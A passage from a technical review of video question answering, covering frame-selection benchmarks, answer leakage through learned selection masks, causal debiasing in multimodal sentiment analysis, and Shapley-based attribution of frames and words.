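| VideoLLaMA2-AV, correct sound | 82.1 | 100% |

Most of the gain therefore came from the model itself, whose training data included examples from MUSIC-AVQA. The model also used the sound, since the wrong soundtrack lowered its accuracy. But the share of the gain that depends on sound is 8% when silence replaces the original soundtrack and 31% when another video's soundtrack does, so any report of this share should state which replacement was used.

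### Papers that report larger gains

In other recent work, selection helped much more than it did in Lin's audit. Zhang, Nautiyal and colleagues (2026), in *ProbFaS*, compared their own selector and fourteen others with uniform sampling. They used Qwen3-VL-8B as the answering model throughout and ran the other selectors from their released code.

ProbFaS uses BLIP-2, an image-text model, to score one frame per second against the question and its answer options. It then prompts the answering model with 64 of these frames, one at a time, to judge whether each helps answer the question. ProbFaS uses these yes-or-no judgments to correct the BLIP-2 scores, including those of nearby frames that the answering model was not given. Finally, it picks frames that score well and are spread over time.

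The table shows gains over uniform sampling in percentage points. The last column leaves out AKS, which returned empty selections for budgets below 32 frames here too.

| Benchmark | ProbFaS, 8 frames | ProbFaS, 32 frames | ProbFaS, 128 frames | Other selectors, 8 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | +7.6 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +0.6 to +6.1 |
| MLVU | +14.7 | +13.5 | +5.3 | +7.3 to +14.1 |
| LongVideoBench | +9.7 | +8.8 | +3.7 | +1.6 to +8.5 |

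The gains from frame selection shrink as the number of frames grows, because uniform sampling misses less. At 128 frames, several selectors did worse than uniform sampling on at least one benchmark. A claim that selection helps therefore needs to include the number of frames.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two other models, LLaVA-Video-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, on the frames that ProbFaS chose with Qwen3-VL-8B. With 32 frames, accuracy was 2.2 to 7.3 points higher than with uniformly sampled frames. The selected frames must therefore contain something useful to more than one model.

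Part of the disagreement with Lin comes from the choice of benchmark. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, selectors gained least on Video-MME, the only benchmark on which Lin ran the full 900-question comparison. Video length also differed, since the 7.6-point gain covers short, medium and long videos, while Lin used only long ones.

ProbFaS also searched for frames much more finely. Lin's three ported rules chose from 256 frames per video. In the 44-minute video Lin uses to illustrate the problem, that is about one candidate every ten seconds, so an event that lasts a few seconds could fall between candidates. ProbFaS would consider more than 2,600 frames from the same video.

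Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) address this limit in *FORTE* by separating the number of frames a system can score from the number it can pass to the answering model. FORTE scores some evenly spaced frames, predicts which unscored moments are likely to be relevant, and scores more frames there while still covering the rest of the video. Huang and colleagues report that FORTE had the highest average accuracy of the selectors they compared on four long-video benchmarks, at every scoring budget they tried.

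A finer search may not help much if the relevance scores are poor. Zhang and colleagues measured a frame's usefulness by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer when it saw only that frame. Within a typical Video-MME question, the rank correlation between this measure and an image-text score was at most 0.08. For the answering model's yes-or-no judgments, the correlation reached 0.17, which is still weak. Zhang and colleagues also used a better search to find many more frames with high image-text scores, but accuracy barely changed.

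All three of Lin's ported rules rely on image-text scores, which may partly explain their poor results. Those scores can't be the whole explanation, because with 32 frames, BLIP-2 scores alone, combined with ProbFaS's rule for spreading frames over time, beat uniform sampling by 2.6 points on Video-MME and 8.9 on MLVU. The 2.6-point gain would be well within the uncertainty of Lin's results, although the budgets and models differ.

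DAFS instead chooses frames using the attention weights of a smaller multimodal model. Its developers, as quoted by Zhang and colleagues, reported gains of 2.7 to 3.1 points over uniform sampling on the same three benchmarks with LLaVA-Video-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. The developers used their own setup, so ranking DAFS directly against ProbFaS would not be fair.

ProbFaS also takes more computing time than uniform sampling. Choosing the frames took an average of 11.5 seconds per question, while answering from 32 frames took 2 seconds. That extra time could instead be used to process more uniformly sampled frames. On MLVU and LongVideoBench, 32 ProbFaS frames did at least as well as up to 768 uniform ones, but on Video-MME they matched only about 90. The extra time seems worthwhile for questions about particular moments, but less so for questions about the whole video.

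Higher accuracy does not prove that the selected frames contain evidence. When Zhang and colleagues chose frames that made the answering model favour a particular wrong option, it gave that answer on 24.2% of questions, compared with 10.6% when BLIP-2 chose the frames. A selector can therefore influence an answer with misleading frames, and the dependence test would still show a strong effect.

### Why better frames may make no difference

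Lin offers two explanations for the lack of a clear gain. Uniform frames may already contain enough evidence, or the predictor may fail to use better frames when it gets them. The audit does not distinguish between these explanations. A simpler selector would be enough in the first case, but in the second no selector will help until the predictor improves.

Uniformly spaced frames could easily be enough when the answer is visible for much of the video, as with the setting of a film. They are much less likely to be enough for a brief event. Eight frames from a 44-minute video are about six minutes apart, so there is about a 9% chance that one of them shows a 30-second event.

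Which frames are selected seems to make little difference to some models. In Ok and Lee's tests on Video-MME, VideoLLaMA3-2B scored 36.8% with the best frames, 37.4% with the worst and 37.1% with uniform ones. It scored 28.2% with a grey image, so the video did help somewhat. On the same benchmark, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 62.2% with the best frames and 43.4% with the worst, so the frames clearly differed in usefulness. Either VideoLLaMA3-2B did not use that difference, or the way the test supplied its frames did not allow it to.

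A third possible explanation is that the selector did not find better frames, and the weak correlations in Zhang and colleagues' results make this plausible. If the evidence spans are marked, a tester can distinguish the three explanations by giving the same model equal numbers of frames from inside the spans, from outside them and at uniform intervals, and asking only questions that the model cannot answer from the text.

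| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Evidence frames beat uniform frames | The predictor can use better frames, so the selector did not find them |
| Evidence and uniform frames do equally well, and both beat outside frames | Uniform frames already contain enough evidence |
| All three do equally well | The predictor does not use the marked evidence, or frames outside the spans also support the answer |

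"Equally well" here should mean that the scores pass an equivalence test, since a small sample could hide a real difference. The averages can also combine different cases. For example, uniform frames may be enough for half the questions, while the predictor doesn't use the evidence in the rest. The tester can analyse these groups separately by checking whether any uniform frame falls inside the marked span.

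## Selectors that pass the answer through the selection

When a selector and a predictor learn together, the choice of frames can become a code for the answer, and the predictor can use that code instead of what the frames show. Comparing the selected frames with random ones won't reveal this, because random frames break the code and accuracy falls just as it would if the selected frames had contained the evidence.

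### Training the two parts together

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, describe the usual arrangement. The selector receives the whole input x and outputs a mask s, with a 1 for each feature to keep and a 0 for each feature to hide. The predictor receives only the masked input m(x, s), in which a blank replaces every hidden feature. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average of

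log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s)

Here q is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct answer y, R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of features kept, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some methods instead fix the number of features kept.

Several video systems train in a similar way. *End-to-End Video Question Answering with Frame Scoring Mechanisms and Adaptive Sampling* (2024) sends the training signal from the answer back to the frame selector. *Weakly Supervised Gaussian Contrastive Grounding with Large Multimodal Models* (2024) trains its selector on the answer loss plus two losses of its own, and passes on a fixed number of frames. *Locate before Answering* (2022) alternates between training the part that finds the segment and the part that answers from it. This kind of training makes a leak possible, but it doesn't show that any of these systems has one.

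### A code in the mask

Suppose a yes-or-no question is about a three-frame clip in which only the last frame shows the answer. The selector sees all three frames and keeps frame 1 when the answer is yes and frame 2 when it is no. Both of those frames show the same empty hallway. The predictor never sees the last frame, but it can score 100% by learning that a picture in the first position means yes and a picture in the second means no.

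Keeping the last frame, the valid selection, would also score 100% with one frame, so the objective does not favour it over the code. If the answer required two frames, such as one before an event and one after it, the code would still need only one frame, and the objective would favour the code. Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that if the input determines the answer, and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the best solution under such a penalty keeps at most one feature per example.

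A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. In a hypothetical quiz show, the host announces at the start whether the left or the right contestant's score counts. The selector could use the announcement to pick that contestant's frames, then leave the announcement out of the selection even though the answer depends on it.

### Testing with random masks

To expose a code, Jethani and colleagues train a separate predictor on random masks, which keep each feature with probability 0.5 regardless of the input. They then give this predictor the features the selector chose. In the hallway example, the predictor would have seen frame 1 equally often with yes and no, so it would score 50%.

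Their main demonstration uses MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. L2X and INVASE are earlier methods that train the selector and predictor jointly. BASE-X also trains them jointly but otherwise copies the training procedure of REAL-X, the remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose. A predictor given every pixel scores 97.8%.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy with the random-mask predictor (%) |
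|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X kept one pixel out of 784. One pixel isn't enough to identify a digit, so the selector must have recognised the digit and passed it to the predictor through the pixel's position.

The INVASE result is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues observe that INVASE kept nearly the same pixels for every digit, and a mask that never changes carries no information about the digit. INVASE's own predictor was trained on exactly those pixels, while the random-mask predictor was trained on all kinds of selections, so part of the drop may reflect the random-mask predictor's having had less training on those pixels. A tester can reduce this problem by drawing random masks that keep as many features as the selector does.

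Retraining a predictor on the selector's own masks would remove the difference in practice, but the new predictor could learn how the masks encode the answer. The risk extends beyond jointly trained selectors. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) finds that masks made from ordinary importance scores can also carry information that a retrained model uses, especially when the label depends on whether two inputs differ.

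Jethani and colleagues repeated the test on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. L2X fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with the random-mask predictor, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Both lower scores are near chance. Two radiologists also ranked the methods' selections for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29. The radiologists judged only the evidence in the selected regions, so their rankings don't show whether the predictor used it.

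### What REAL-X still misses

REAL-X trains its selector to choose features that lead the random-mask predictor to the correct answer. Because that predictor learns only from random masks, the two can't develop an arbitrary code like the one in the hallway example. On three artificial data sets in which one feature determines which others matter, REAL-X always kept that feature, while the jointly trained methods kept it 24% to 62% of the time. On one of these data sets, L2X kept it only 24.3% of the time, yet scored slightly higher with the random-mask predictor than with its own. A test based on accuracy can therefore miss this kind of omission.

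Random masks also don't stop a selector from choosing one-sided evidence. For example, a clip might have three frames, each equally likely to show a smile or a frown, where the correct label is whichever expression appears more often. One frame chosen at random agrees with the label 75% of the time, but a selector with access to all three frames can always pass on one that agrees. A predictor trained on random masks will be right every time, because it has correctly learned that the label is more likely to match the expression in the frame it receives. The single frame therefore appears to support 100% accuracy, but 25 points of that come from the selector's access to the other two frames.

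*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) deliberately exploited this weakness. For each movie review, it selected ten tokens based on how strongly they were associated with the label a model had already predicted. The random-mask predictor scored 83.7% on these selections, high enough for them to pass the test.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an exact condition for avoiding both kinds of leak: the probability of a selection may depend only on the values of the features it includes. The smile selector violates this condition because whether it shows a smile in frame 1 depends on the two frames it hides.

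To test existing methods, Oosterhuis and colleagues built a problem with ten yes-or-no features and calculated the best possible performance without a leak for each number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, TabNet, and REAL-X all beat that limit, so all four must leak. TabNet predicted every label perfectly from two features, which the formula for the labels makes impossible without a leak.

### Selecting without seeing the rest

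Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a selector called SUWR, short for sequential unmasking without reversion. It starts with every feature hidden. At each step, it either stops or reveals more features, based only on the values already revealed. It can't hide a feature again after revealing it, so values that stay hidden can't influence the selection.

In the smile example, such a selector would reveal two frames and stop if they agreed, since the third could not change the majority. Otherwise it would reveal the third. It would always be right but would need 2.5 frames on average, which more accurately reflects how much evidence the label requires.

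On separate test examples from six artificial data sets, SUWR distinguished the two labels at least as well as the four earlier methods. It also did better than REAL-X on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leaks make the other methods more likely to overfit.

The selector has to make its first choice before seeing any features, so that choice is the same for every image. Each further step requires another run of the selector, which takes a lot of computation when there are many features. SUWR guarantees only that the prediction used nothing outside the selection. A selector that revealed the television channel's logo in the sarcasm clips would satisfy this condition and still rely on a shortcut.

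### Checking a frame selector

Most of this evidence comes from small images and artificial data, and published random-mask tests of question-aware frame selectors are hard to find. The argument still applies to video. A selector that picks 8 of 32 frames has about 10.5 million possible selections, and it needs only four of them to encode the answer to a four-option question. A selector could also encode the answer in the timestamps or the number of frames it keeps. Even without either, it could keep bright frames for yes and dark ones for no.

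A random-mask test for video could work as follows:

1. Set aside the questions that the predictor can answer from text alone.
2. Train a copy of the predictor on randomly chosen frames, the same number that the selector keeps.
3. Give this copy the selector's frames, and compare its accuracy with that of the original predictor.
4. Give it random frames too, to see whether the selected frames contain anything more useful.

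The tester should remove the hidden frames before the video encoder runs, because the encoder can mix their content into the tokens of the kept frames.

It takes fewer resources to test the selected frames on a predictor that never trained with the selector. *Efficient Frame Selection for Long Videos at Test Time* (2026) passes one selector's frames to three answering models without changing their weights. With 32 frames, accuracy rose over uniform sampling by up to 3.5 points on Video-MME and 6.8 points on MLVU. A code developed in joint training would be useless to a model that wasn't part of that training. The selector could still have chosen one-sided evidence, because such evidence steers any competent predictor toward the selector's answer.

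Zhang and colleagues count a selected frame as a key frame if the answering model, given only that frame, assigns the correct answer a probability of at least 0.5. In their seven worked examples, most of the wrong answers matched those the model gave with no frames, which is another reason to set aside questions that text alone can answer. Scoring each frame separately prevents the selector from passing the answer through the order or number of frames, but it misses frames that are informative only together.

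Another check adds material that can't contain the answer. In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) put a handwritten digit and a picture of clothing side by side in random order and asked only for the digit. They treat any selection from the clothing as a sign that the predictor is using the mask. For video, one could join an unrelated clip to the original and count how many frames the selector takes from it. A few such frames might be ordinary mistakes, but if accuracy stays high when nearly all the selected frames come from the unrelated clip, that would be strong evidence that the choice of frames encodes the answer.

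Senetaire and colleagues also criticise REAL-X's experiments for replacing hidden features with zero, which can be a real value, such as a black pixel. When they instead filled the gaps with plausible values drawn at random, their selector took fewer pixels from the wrong picture. Black frames could cause similar confusion in video, since films contain real ones.

SUWR might suit video questions better than its blind first step suggests, because the selector can use the question to choose the first frame. If the question asks about the end of the video, for example, the selector can start with a late frame. This doesn't create a leak, since the predictor always receives the question too. An agent that searches clip by clip has the same structure, but only if the answering model receives every clip the agent inspected. If the agent inspects twenty clips and passes on only three, its choice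 of those three can carry information about the other seventeen.

### Gate values are not importance scores

Soft gates multiply features by values between 0 and 1. The size of a gate doesn't reliably show how important a feature is, because the gate's output also depends on the size of the feature. A gate of 0.1 on a feature of size 10 outputs 1, the same as a gate of 1 on a feature of size 1.

Multiplying the gate by the feature isn't enough either, because the next layer applies weights of its own:

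contribution = weight × gate × feature

If a network halves every gate on one channel and doubles the weights that follow, the product of gate and weight stays the same. Someone reading the gates would think the channel had become less important, although the output had not changed. Gates can be used to rank features only if the features have comparable sizes and the later weights scale them equally, which training does not ensure. Attention weights have the same problem when people use them as explanations.

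It is safer to replace the gated value with its average over many clips and measure how much the output changes. If two channels carry the same information, the tester should replace both, since replacing only one may not change the output.

Soft gates can also leak the answer. If a channel always has the value 1, its gated value equals the gate, and the predictor can use that number directly. For example, the selector could set the gate to 0.8 for yes and 0.9 for no. A random-mask test of a gated model should therefore draw random values between 0 and 1, not just zeros and ones.

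### Exchanging the rest of the video

Some methods try to train a selector to make valid choices. *Invariant Grounding for Video Question Answering* notes that videos showing a running track mostly have the answer "race", so a model may answer "race" even when the man on the track is jumping. Its method, IGV, splits each video into 16 clips. For each question, a selector assigns every clip either to the causal scene, which should contain the evidence, or to the complement, which is everything else. The assignment is all-or-nothing because soft weights would let part of the complement through.

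Training combines three requirements:

- The predictor should answer correctly from the causal scene alone.
- Given only the complement, it should assign the same probability to every answer.
- When clips from other training videos replace the complement, its answer should match the one it gives from the causal scene alone.

Training with the first requirement alone is ordinary joint training. On MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short videos, it gave 36.0% accuracy, compared with 36.1% for the same base model without a selector. Adding the second requirement raised accuracy to 37.4%, adding the third instead raised it to 38.2%, and using all three gave 40.8%. On NExT-QA, IGV scored 51.3%, compared with 50.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

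These gains show that the extra requirements helped on the data sets' official test splits. The main experiments didn't include a test set where the accidental correlations had changed, so they don't show that IGV stops relying on those correlations.

The method assumes that, once the question and the causal scene are known, the rest of the video adds no information about the answer. But the selector must find the causal scene without labels. If it puts the track in the causal scene, the exchange never removes the track. Jumping clips should predict "jump" better than the track does when the training data contain enough people jumping on tracks. If every track video shows a race, the three requirements can't distinguish the track from the race.

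The exchange can also change the correct answer. If the question is "What is the man doing?" and the original answer is "jump", a replacement clip of another man swimming makes "swim" a reasonable answer too. IGV's replacements are meant to exclude scenes relevant to the question, but its developers acknowledge that the exchange may introduce new shortcuts. However, the new clips fill the gaps left by the removed ones, which makes it harder to leak the answer through a code based on empty positions.

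### Causal methods in sentiment analysis

Sentiment analysis research has gone further in testing models on changed correlations. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Out-of-distribution Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) used MOSI and MOSEI, two collections of YouTube clips in which people give opinions. In the MOSEI training data, "movie" occurs mostly in negative clips. They repeatedly swapped samples between the training pool and a test set until such links between words and sentiment differed between the two sets by a chosen amount.

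Sun and colleagues' method, CLUE, trains a text-only model next to a multimodal one. To estimate the direct influence of the words, it replaces the multimodal model's output with a constant and computes a text score. It then subtracts a share of that text score from the full score. On the shifted MOSEI test, this raised the accuracy of three models by 2.3 to 5.0 points. Sun and colleagues subtracted the text score only on the shifted tests and used the full score on ordinary ones, so anyone applying the method would need to know in advance which kind of clip they had. Subtraction is also only appropriate if the direct influence of the words is the harmful part, but words such as "it is great" are often valid evidence by themselves.

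*Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids separate rules for the two kinds of test. Its system, MMCI, links words, moments of video and moments of sound in a network. MMCI gives each link a "causal" weight and a "shortcut" weight that add up to 1, and uses the weights to produce two sets of features. It is trained to predict the sentiment from the causal features and to give every sentiment class equal probability from the shortcut features. During training, MMCI also adds shortcut features from other clips to each clip's causal features and requires the prediction to stay correct. After training, it uses only the causal features.

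The mixing approximates a formula from causal inference called backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(M)) = Σ P(Y | M, z) P(z)

M is the combined representation of words, picture and sound, Y is the sentiment, and z is a context that might mislead the model, such as a background colour. The formula averages the prediction over all contexts, weighting each by how common it is overall rather than by how often it accompanies M. This breaks the accidental link if z covers every misleading context. Nobody has a list of those contexts, so MMCI uses the shortcut features it has learned instead.

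On the ordinary MOSI test, MMCI scored 89.3% at separating positive from negative clips, compared with 88.2% for ITHP, the strongest conventional model tested. On the shifted test that Sun and colleagues built, MMCI scored 83.3% and ITHP 81.3%. MMCI's lead grew from 1.1 to 2.0 points, as one would expect if MMCI relied less on accidental correlations. But the shifted test contains only 12 videos, or roughly 280 clips at MOSI's average of about 24 per video, so a two-point lead amounts to about six clips.

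CLUE scored 79.9% on the same test, but part of MMCI's advantage over it may come from a better language model. In another comparison by Jiang and colleagues, changing only the language model raised a different system's accuracy from 84.7% to 87.2%. They tested how much each part of MMCI helps only on the ordinary MOSI data, so those results don't show which part helps when correlations change.

The more serious limitation for checking video features is that the shifted test mainly changes the links between words and sentiment. MMCI scored 87.9% on the ordinary test with words alone, and adding picture and sound raised the score by only 1.4 points. The shifted result therefore provides little evidence about whether MMCI selects valid visual features.

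Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their training can't guarantee a clean separation of causal features from shortcuts. In the sarcasm clips from two television channels, MMCI could treat the logo as causal and the face as a shortcut and still satisfy all its training requirements, because the logo predicts the label as well as the face does.

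## Which frames and words drove one decision

Comparing accuracy with and without an input measures that input's effect across a whole test set. Explaining why a model called one clip sarcastic requires an attribution, which scores how much each input feature moved that output. The score measures a feature's influence whether or not the model should have relied on it, so a channel logo that decided the output should score high even though its link to the label is accidental.

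### Dividing the credit between video and text

Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are input features, and the payoff v is the model's score for an answer when it has only some of them. Add the features one at a time in some order, and note how much the payoff changes when each one joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all n! possible orders:

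φᵢ = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i)]

The values add up to the payoff with every feature minus the payoff with none. Two features that always have the same effect get the same value, and a feature that never changes the payoff gets zero.

This example uses the sarcasm model that follows the correct rule and the first collection of clips, where 80 of 100 faces are flat. The model scores +1 for sarcastic and −1 for sincere. When the video or the text is missing, the payoff is the model's average score with each video or text in the collection put in its place. EMAP uses the same averages.

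| | Flat face, praise | Smile, complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff with nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff with video only | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff with text only | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Payoff with both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of video | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of text | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Interaction | 0.4 | 1.6 |

For the flat face with praise, the video and text can be added in two orders. If the video comes first, it adds 0 and the text adds 1. If the text comes first, it adds 0.6 and the video adds 0.4. The averages, 0.2 for video and 0.8 for text, are the Shapley values. The interaction, which is what the two add together beyond their separate effects, is 1 − 0 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.4, and the Shapley value gives half of it to each modality.

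For the smile with a complaint, the shares of credit reverse, with most going to the video. The text alone scores −0.6 because a complaint usually comes with a flat face and so suggests sincerity. Adding the smile raises the score by 1.6.

The model uses the correct rule both times, so a modality's share does not measure whether the features are valid. An 80% share for either text or video does not show whether the model uses a shortcut. In the clips from two television channels, a model that relies on the logo has the same payoffs as one that relies on the face, and therefore the same shares. To tell these models apart, a tester would have to treat the logo and the face as separate players, and hide one while keeping the other.

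### Frames and words as players

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, used Shapley values to measure how much each frame and word in a multiple-choice video question contributed to a model's raw score for the letter of the correct answer. They tested six models on 50 questions from EgoSchema and 60 each from HD-EPIC, MVBench and LVBench. When a model answers incorrectly, the values explain the score of the correct answer rather than the one it chose, although the scores for the wrong answers showed similar overall patterns.

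The number of possible combinations doubles with each added feature, so Pollard and Wray estimated the values from 5,000 combinations per question. They calculated two summaries from the absolute values, which ignore whether a feature raised or lowered the score. The modality contribution is each modality's share of the total, counting the question and the answer options as separate modalities. The per-feature contribution averages the values of a modality's frames or words instead of summing them, so a long video doesn't score higher just because it has more frames. In both summaries, each modality would score 0.33 if all three contributed equally.

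The table shows the EgoSchema results for the four models built on large language models.

| Model | Frames | Contribution of video | Per-feature contribution of video | Accuracy | Accuracy with all frames black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LongVA | 128 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

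Without the video, VideoLLaMA3's accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.44, meaning it answers 13 fewer of the 50 questions correctly. The model therefore relies on the video, even though the average frame counts for only about a third as much as the average question word (0.14 against 0.40).

Redundant frames would produce this pattern. Suppose the model needs only one of 20 similar frames to answer correctly, so the payoff is 1 if it sees any of them and 0 if it sees none. Each frame then gets a Shapley value of 1/20, or 0.05. Hiding one frame doesn't change the payoff, but hiding all 20 reduces it to 0. EgoSchema's videos last three minutes, so sampling 180 frames gives one per second, and neighbouring frames often look alike.

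Redundancy lowers each frame's score but not the video's total, because the 20 small values still add up to 1. The video's total may look small by comparison because dropping the signs inflates the text's total. The answer options contain about 109 words per question, some of which raise the correct answer's score while others lower it. Two words with values of +2 and −2 have no net effect, but they add 4 to the text's total. The video's total is also only loosely related to accuracy. LLaVA-Video loses as much accuracy as VideoLLaMA3 when the frames are black, though its video contribution is only half as large.

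Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, give further reason to distrust such sums. They paired pictures of numbers with texts containing unrelated numbers, then trained one classifier to report the number in the picture and another to report the number in the text. MM-SHAP, an earlier method, adds up the absolute values for patches and words much as Pollard and Wray do for frames and words. It identified the right modality for 97% of inputs to the text classifier but only 28% of inputs to the picture classifier. Two methods that treat each whole modality as a single player were right every time. It therefore seems best to treat frames as players when asking which frames mattered, and whole modalities as players when asking whether the video mattered.

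Sampling error is another concern. A typical EgoSchema question gives VideoLLaMA3 about 313 features, so 5,000 sampled combinations amount to only about 16 per feature. Pollard and Wray checked that 5,000 combinations were enough by comparing them with 10,000, but only for FrozenBiLM, which receives ten frames. In one VideoLLaMA3 example, frames with nearly identical content got very different values. True duplicates should get equal values, so either the estimates are noisy or the model is sensitive to a frame's position in the sequence.

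Such noise could also explain why the frame rankings of VideoLLaMA3 and other models had almost no correlation with Gemini's ranking of the same frames by importance. Pollard and Wray conclude that the models often focus on irrelevant frames, but the order of frames means little when many are interchangeable, and Gemini's ranking comes from only one model. Treating each shot as one player would reduce the noise, because there would be fewer values to estimate, and would leave fewer duplicates to share the credit.

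Pollard and Wray also removed the frames with negative values, about 35% of the total, and VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema rose from 0.70 to 0.82. This suggests the values have some connection to the model's behaviour. It does not show how much a better frame selector would improve accuracy, because calculating the values required the correct answer.

### What replaces a hidden frame

A method that hides a frame must replace it with something, and the replacement can determine the result. The table reuses the example of the flat face with praise and the model that follows the correct rule, changing only the replacement for a missing face.

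| Replacement for the face | Payoff with text only | Value of video | Value of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from the first collection, 80% flat | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Faces from the second collection, 20% flat | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Black frame that the model treats as a flat face | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Black frame that the model treats as a smile | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are valid answers to different questions, because they compare the clip with different collections. The last two depend on how the model happens to respond to a black frame. If every training clip showed a face, the model never learned what a black frame means, and it may respond as it would to either expression. Video then gets either none of the credit or all of it, and neither result describes how the model handles real clips.

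Pollard and Wray replace hidden frames with black ones and hidden words with blank spaces. Shapley sampling hides about half the features on average, so the model typically receives a video with many black frames and a question with half its words missing. Few training examples are likely to look like this.

Hiding text distorted the result of one of Pollard and Wray's tests. They blanked the words that had raised the correct option's score, which should have lowered accuracy. Instead, accuracy rose slightly, probably because the damaged option stood out from the others. Direct measurements of this distortion are hard to find for video. But in Lin's test of the musical-performance model, how much the sound seemed to matter depended greatly on whether it was replaced with silence or another video's soundtrack.

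Other replacements also have faults. Repeating a neighbouring frame keeps the video looking natural, but the neighbour may contain the information the tester meant to hide. Deleting the frame shortens the video and changes the timing. Frames from another video are real pictures, but the combination may make no sense. A tester can calculate the scores with two replacements and rely only on the frames that rank highly in both.

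### Scoring pairs of features

A score for each frame and each word doesn't show which frame the model combined with which word. Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, extend the Shapley approach to pairs, each consisting of one image patch and one word. For a set S of other features that stay visible, they calculate

Δ(S) = v(S with both) − v(S with the patch) − v(S with the word) + v(S)

and average this over many randomly chosen sets S. With the face and the words as the only players, S is empty and Δ is the 0.4 from the sarcasm example. A positive score means that the pair adds more together than separately. A negative score can mean that the patch and the word conflict, but it can also mean that they are redundant. If either one is enough for the full payoff, Δ is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

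Neither a positive nor a negative interaction shows whether the model reasoned well. When asked "Are both dogs white?" about a picture of a white dog and a brown one, a model correctly answered no, although negative interactions outweighed positive ones. When asked the colour of the top of a bottle in a refrigerator, the same model answered "orange" instead of "white", even though positive interactions dominated. Many of these were with colourful objects elsewhere in the refrigerator.

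The method is hard to apply to long videos because it requires so many model runs. Wang and Wang divided each image into 49 patches and sampled up to 128 sets, which took 70 seconds per example on a laptop. They estimate the number of runs by multiplying the number of sampled sets by the number of patches and the number of words. Even with whole frames in place of patches, a 180-frame video and a typical EgoSchema question of 133 words would require about 3 million runs.

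*MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of these runs by using gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. It first takes the gradient of the output with respect to one word, then measures how that gradient changes with each part of the image. For the formula z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃(x₁ × x₂), the result is w₃, the weight on the product. Without the product term the result is zero, so a model that only adds its inputs gets interaction scores of zero.

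A second-order gradient of zero does not always mean that a network does not combine its inputs. Some networks are made of linear pieces, and within each piece this gradient is zero even if the network as a whole combines its inputs. The method also describes only the effect of tiny changes to the actual input, and replacing a smile with a flat face is a large change. Like QUAG, it requires access to the model's internals.

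MultiViz includes one video task, predicting sentiment in the MOSEI clips. People who saw only the importance of each modality's features predicted the model's output correctly 71.7% of the time, compared with 76.7% for people who also saw the interactions. Each group had only three people, and their results varied widely, so this is weak evidence that the interaction scores helped. The test is also indirect, because a person might predict the output by judging the clip's sentiment themselves, without learning how the model reached its answer.

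*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction between types of interaction into the model. Its system, FL-I²MoE, adds separate sub-networks for information unique to one modality, information that both supply, and information available only when the two are combined. The system explains only its own decisions, so using it on an existing video-language model would require replacing that model's fusion step and retraining it. To save computation, it scores pairs only from features that each rank highly on their own, so it could discard the face in the sarcasm clips.

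Kim and colleagues add a separate score for redundancy because a negative interaction has more than one possible cause. The score is high when the better of the two features does almost as well alone as the pair does together. But it is also high when one feature is sufficient and the other is useless. With values of 1 for the word alone, 0 for the patch alone and 1 for both, the score is the same as when each feature is sufficient alone. To confirm that two features are redundant, a tester should also check that the weaker one works without the stronger one.

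### Flagging unusual decisions

Nobody can inspect the attributions for thousands of decisions, so Hasić and colleagues use them to choose which decisions a person should review. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution, first makes small edits to the image and text until the classifier's prediction changes. It then uses the edited pair as the starting point instead of blank inputs. Restoring the original image, the original text or both gives the payoffs for calculating separate image, text and interaction effects. In the sarcasm example, these effects would be 0, 0.6 and 0.4, without splitting the interaction in half.

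The method compares the three numbers with those for a reference group of 100 to 200 ordinary inputs and flags the decisions furthest from their neighbours. In one test, a small mark in the corner of an image indicated the digit 0 in 2% of the data. When the classifier relied on this mark, the image's average share of the attribution rose from about 40% to 75%. In another test, a hospital's marking on chest X-rays indicated an abnormal result. With the review threshold set at 10%, the method flagged every decision based on an image shortcut and 74% of those based on a text shortcut, with no false alarms. Each kind had at most 15 test inputs, so the true rates could be noticeably lower.

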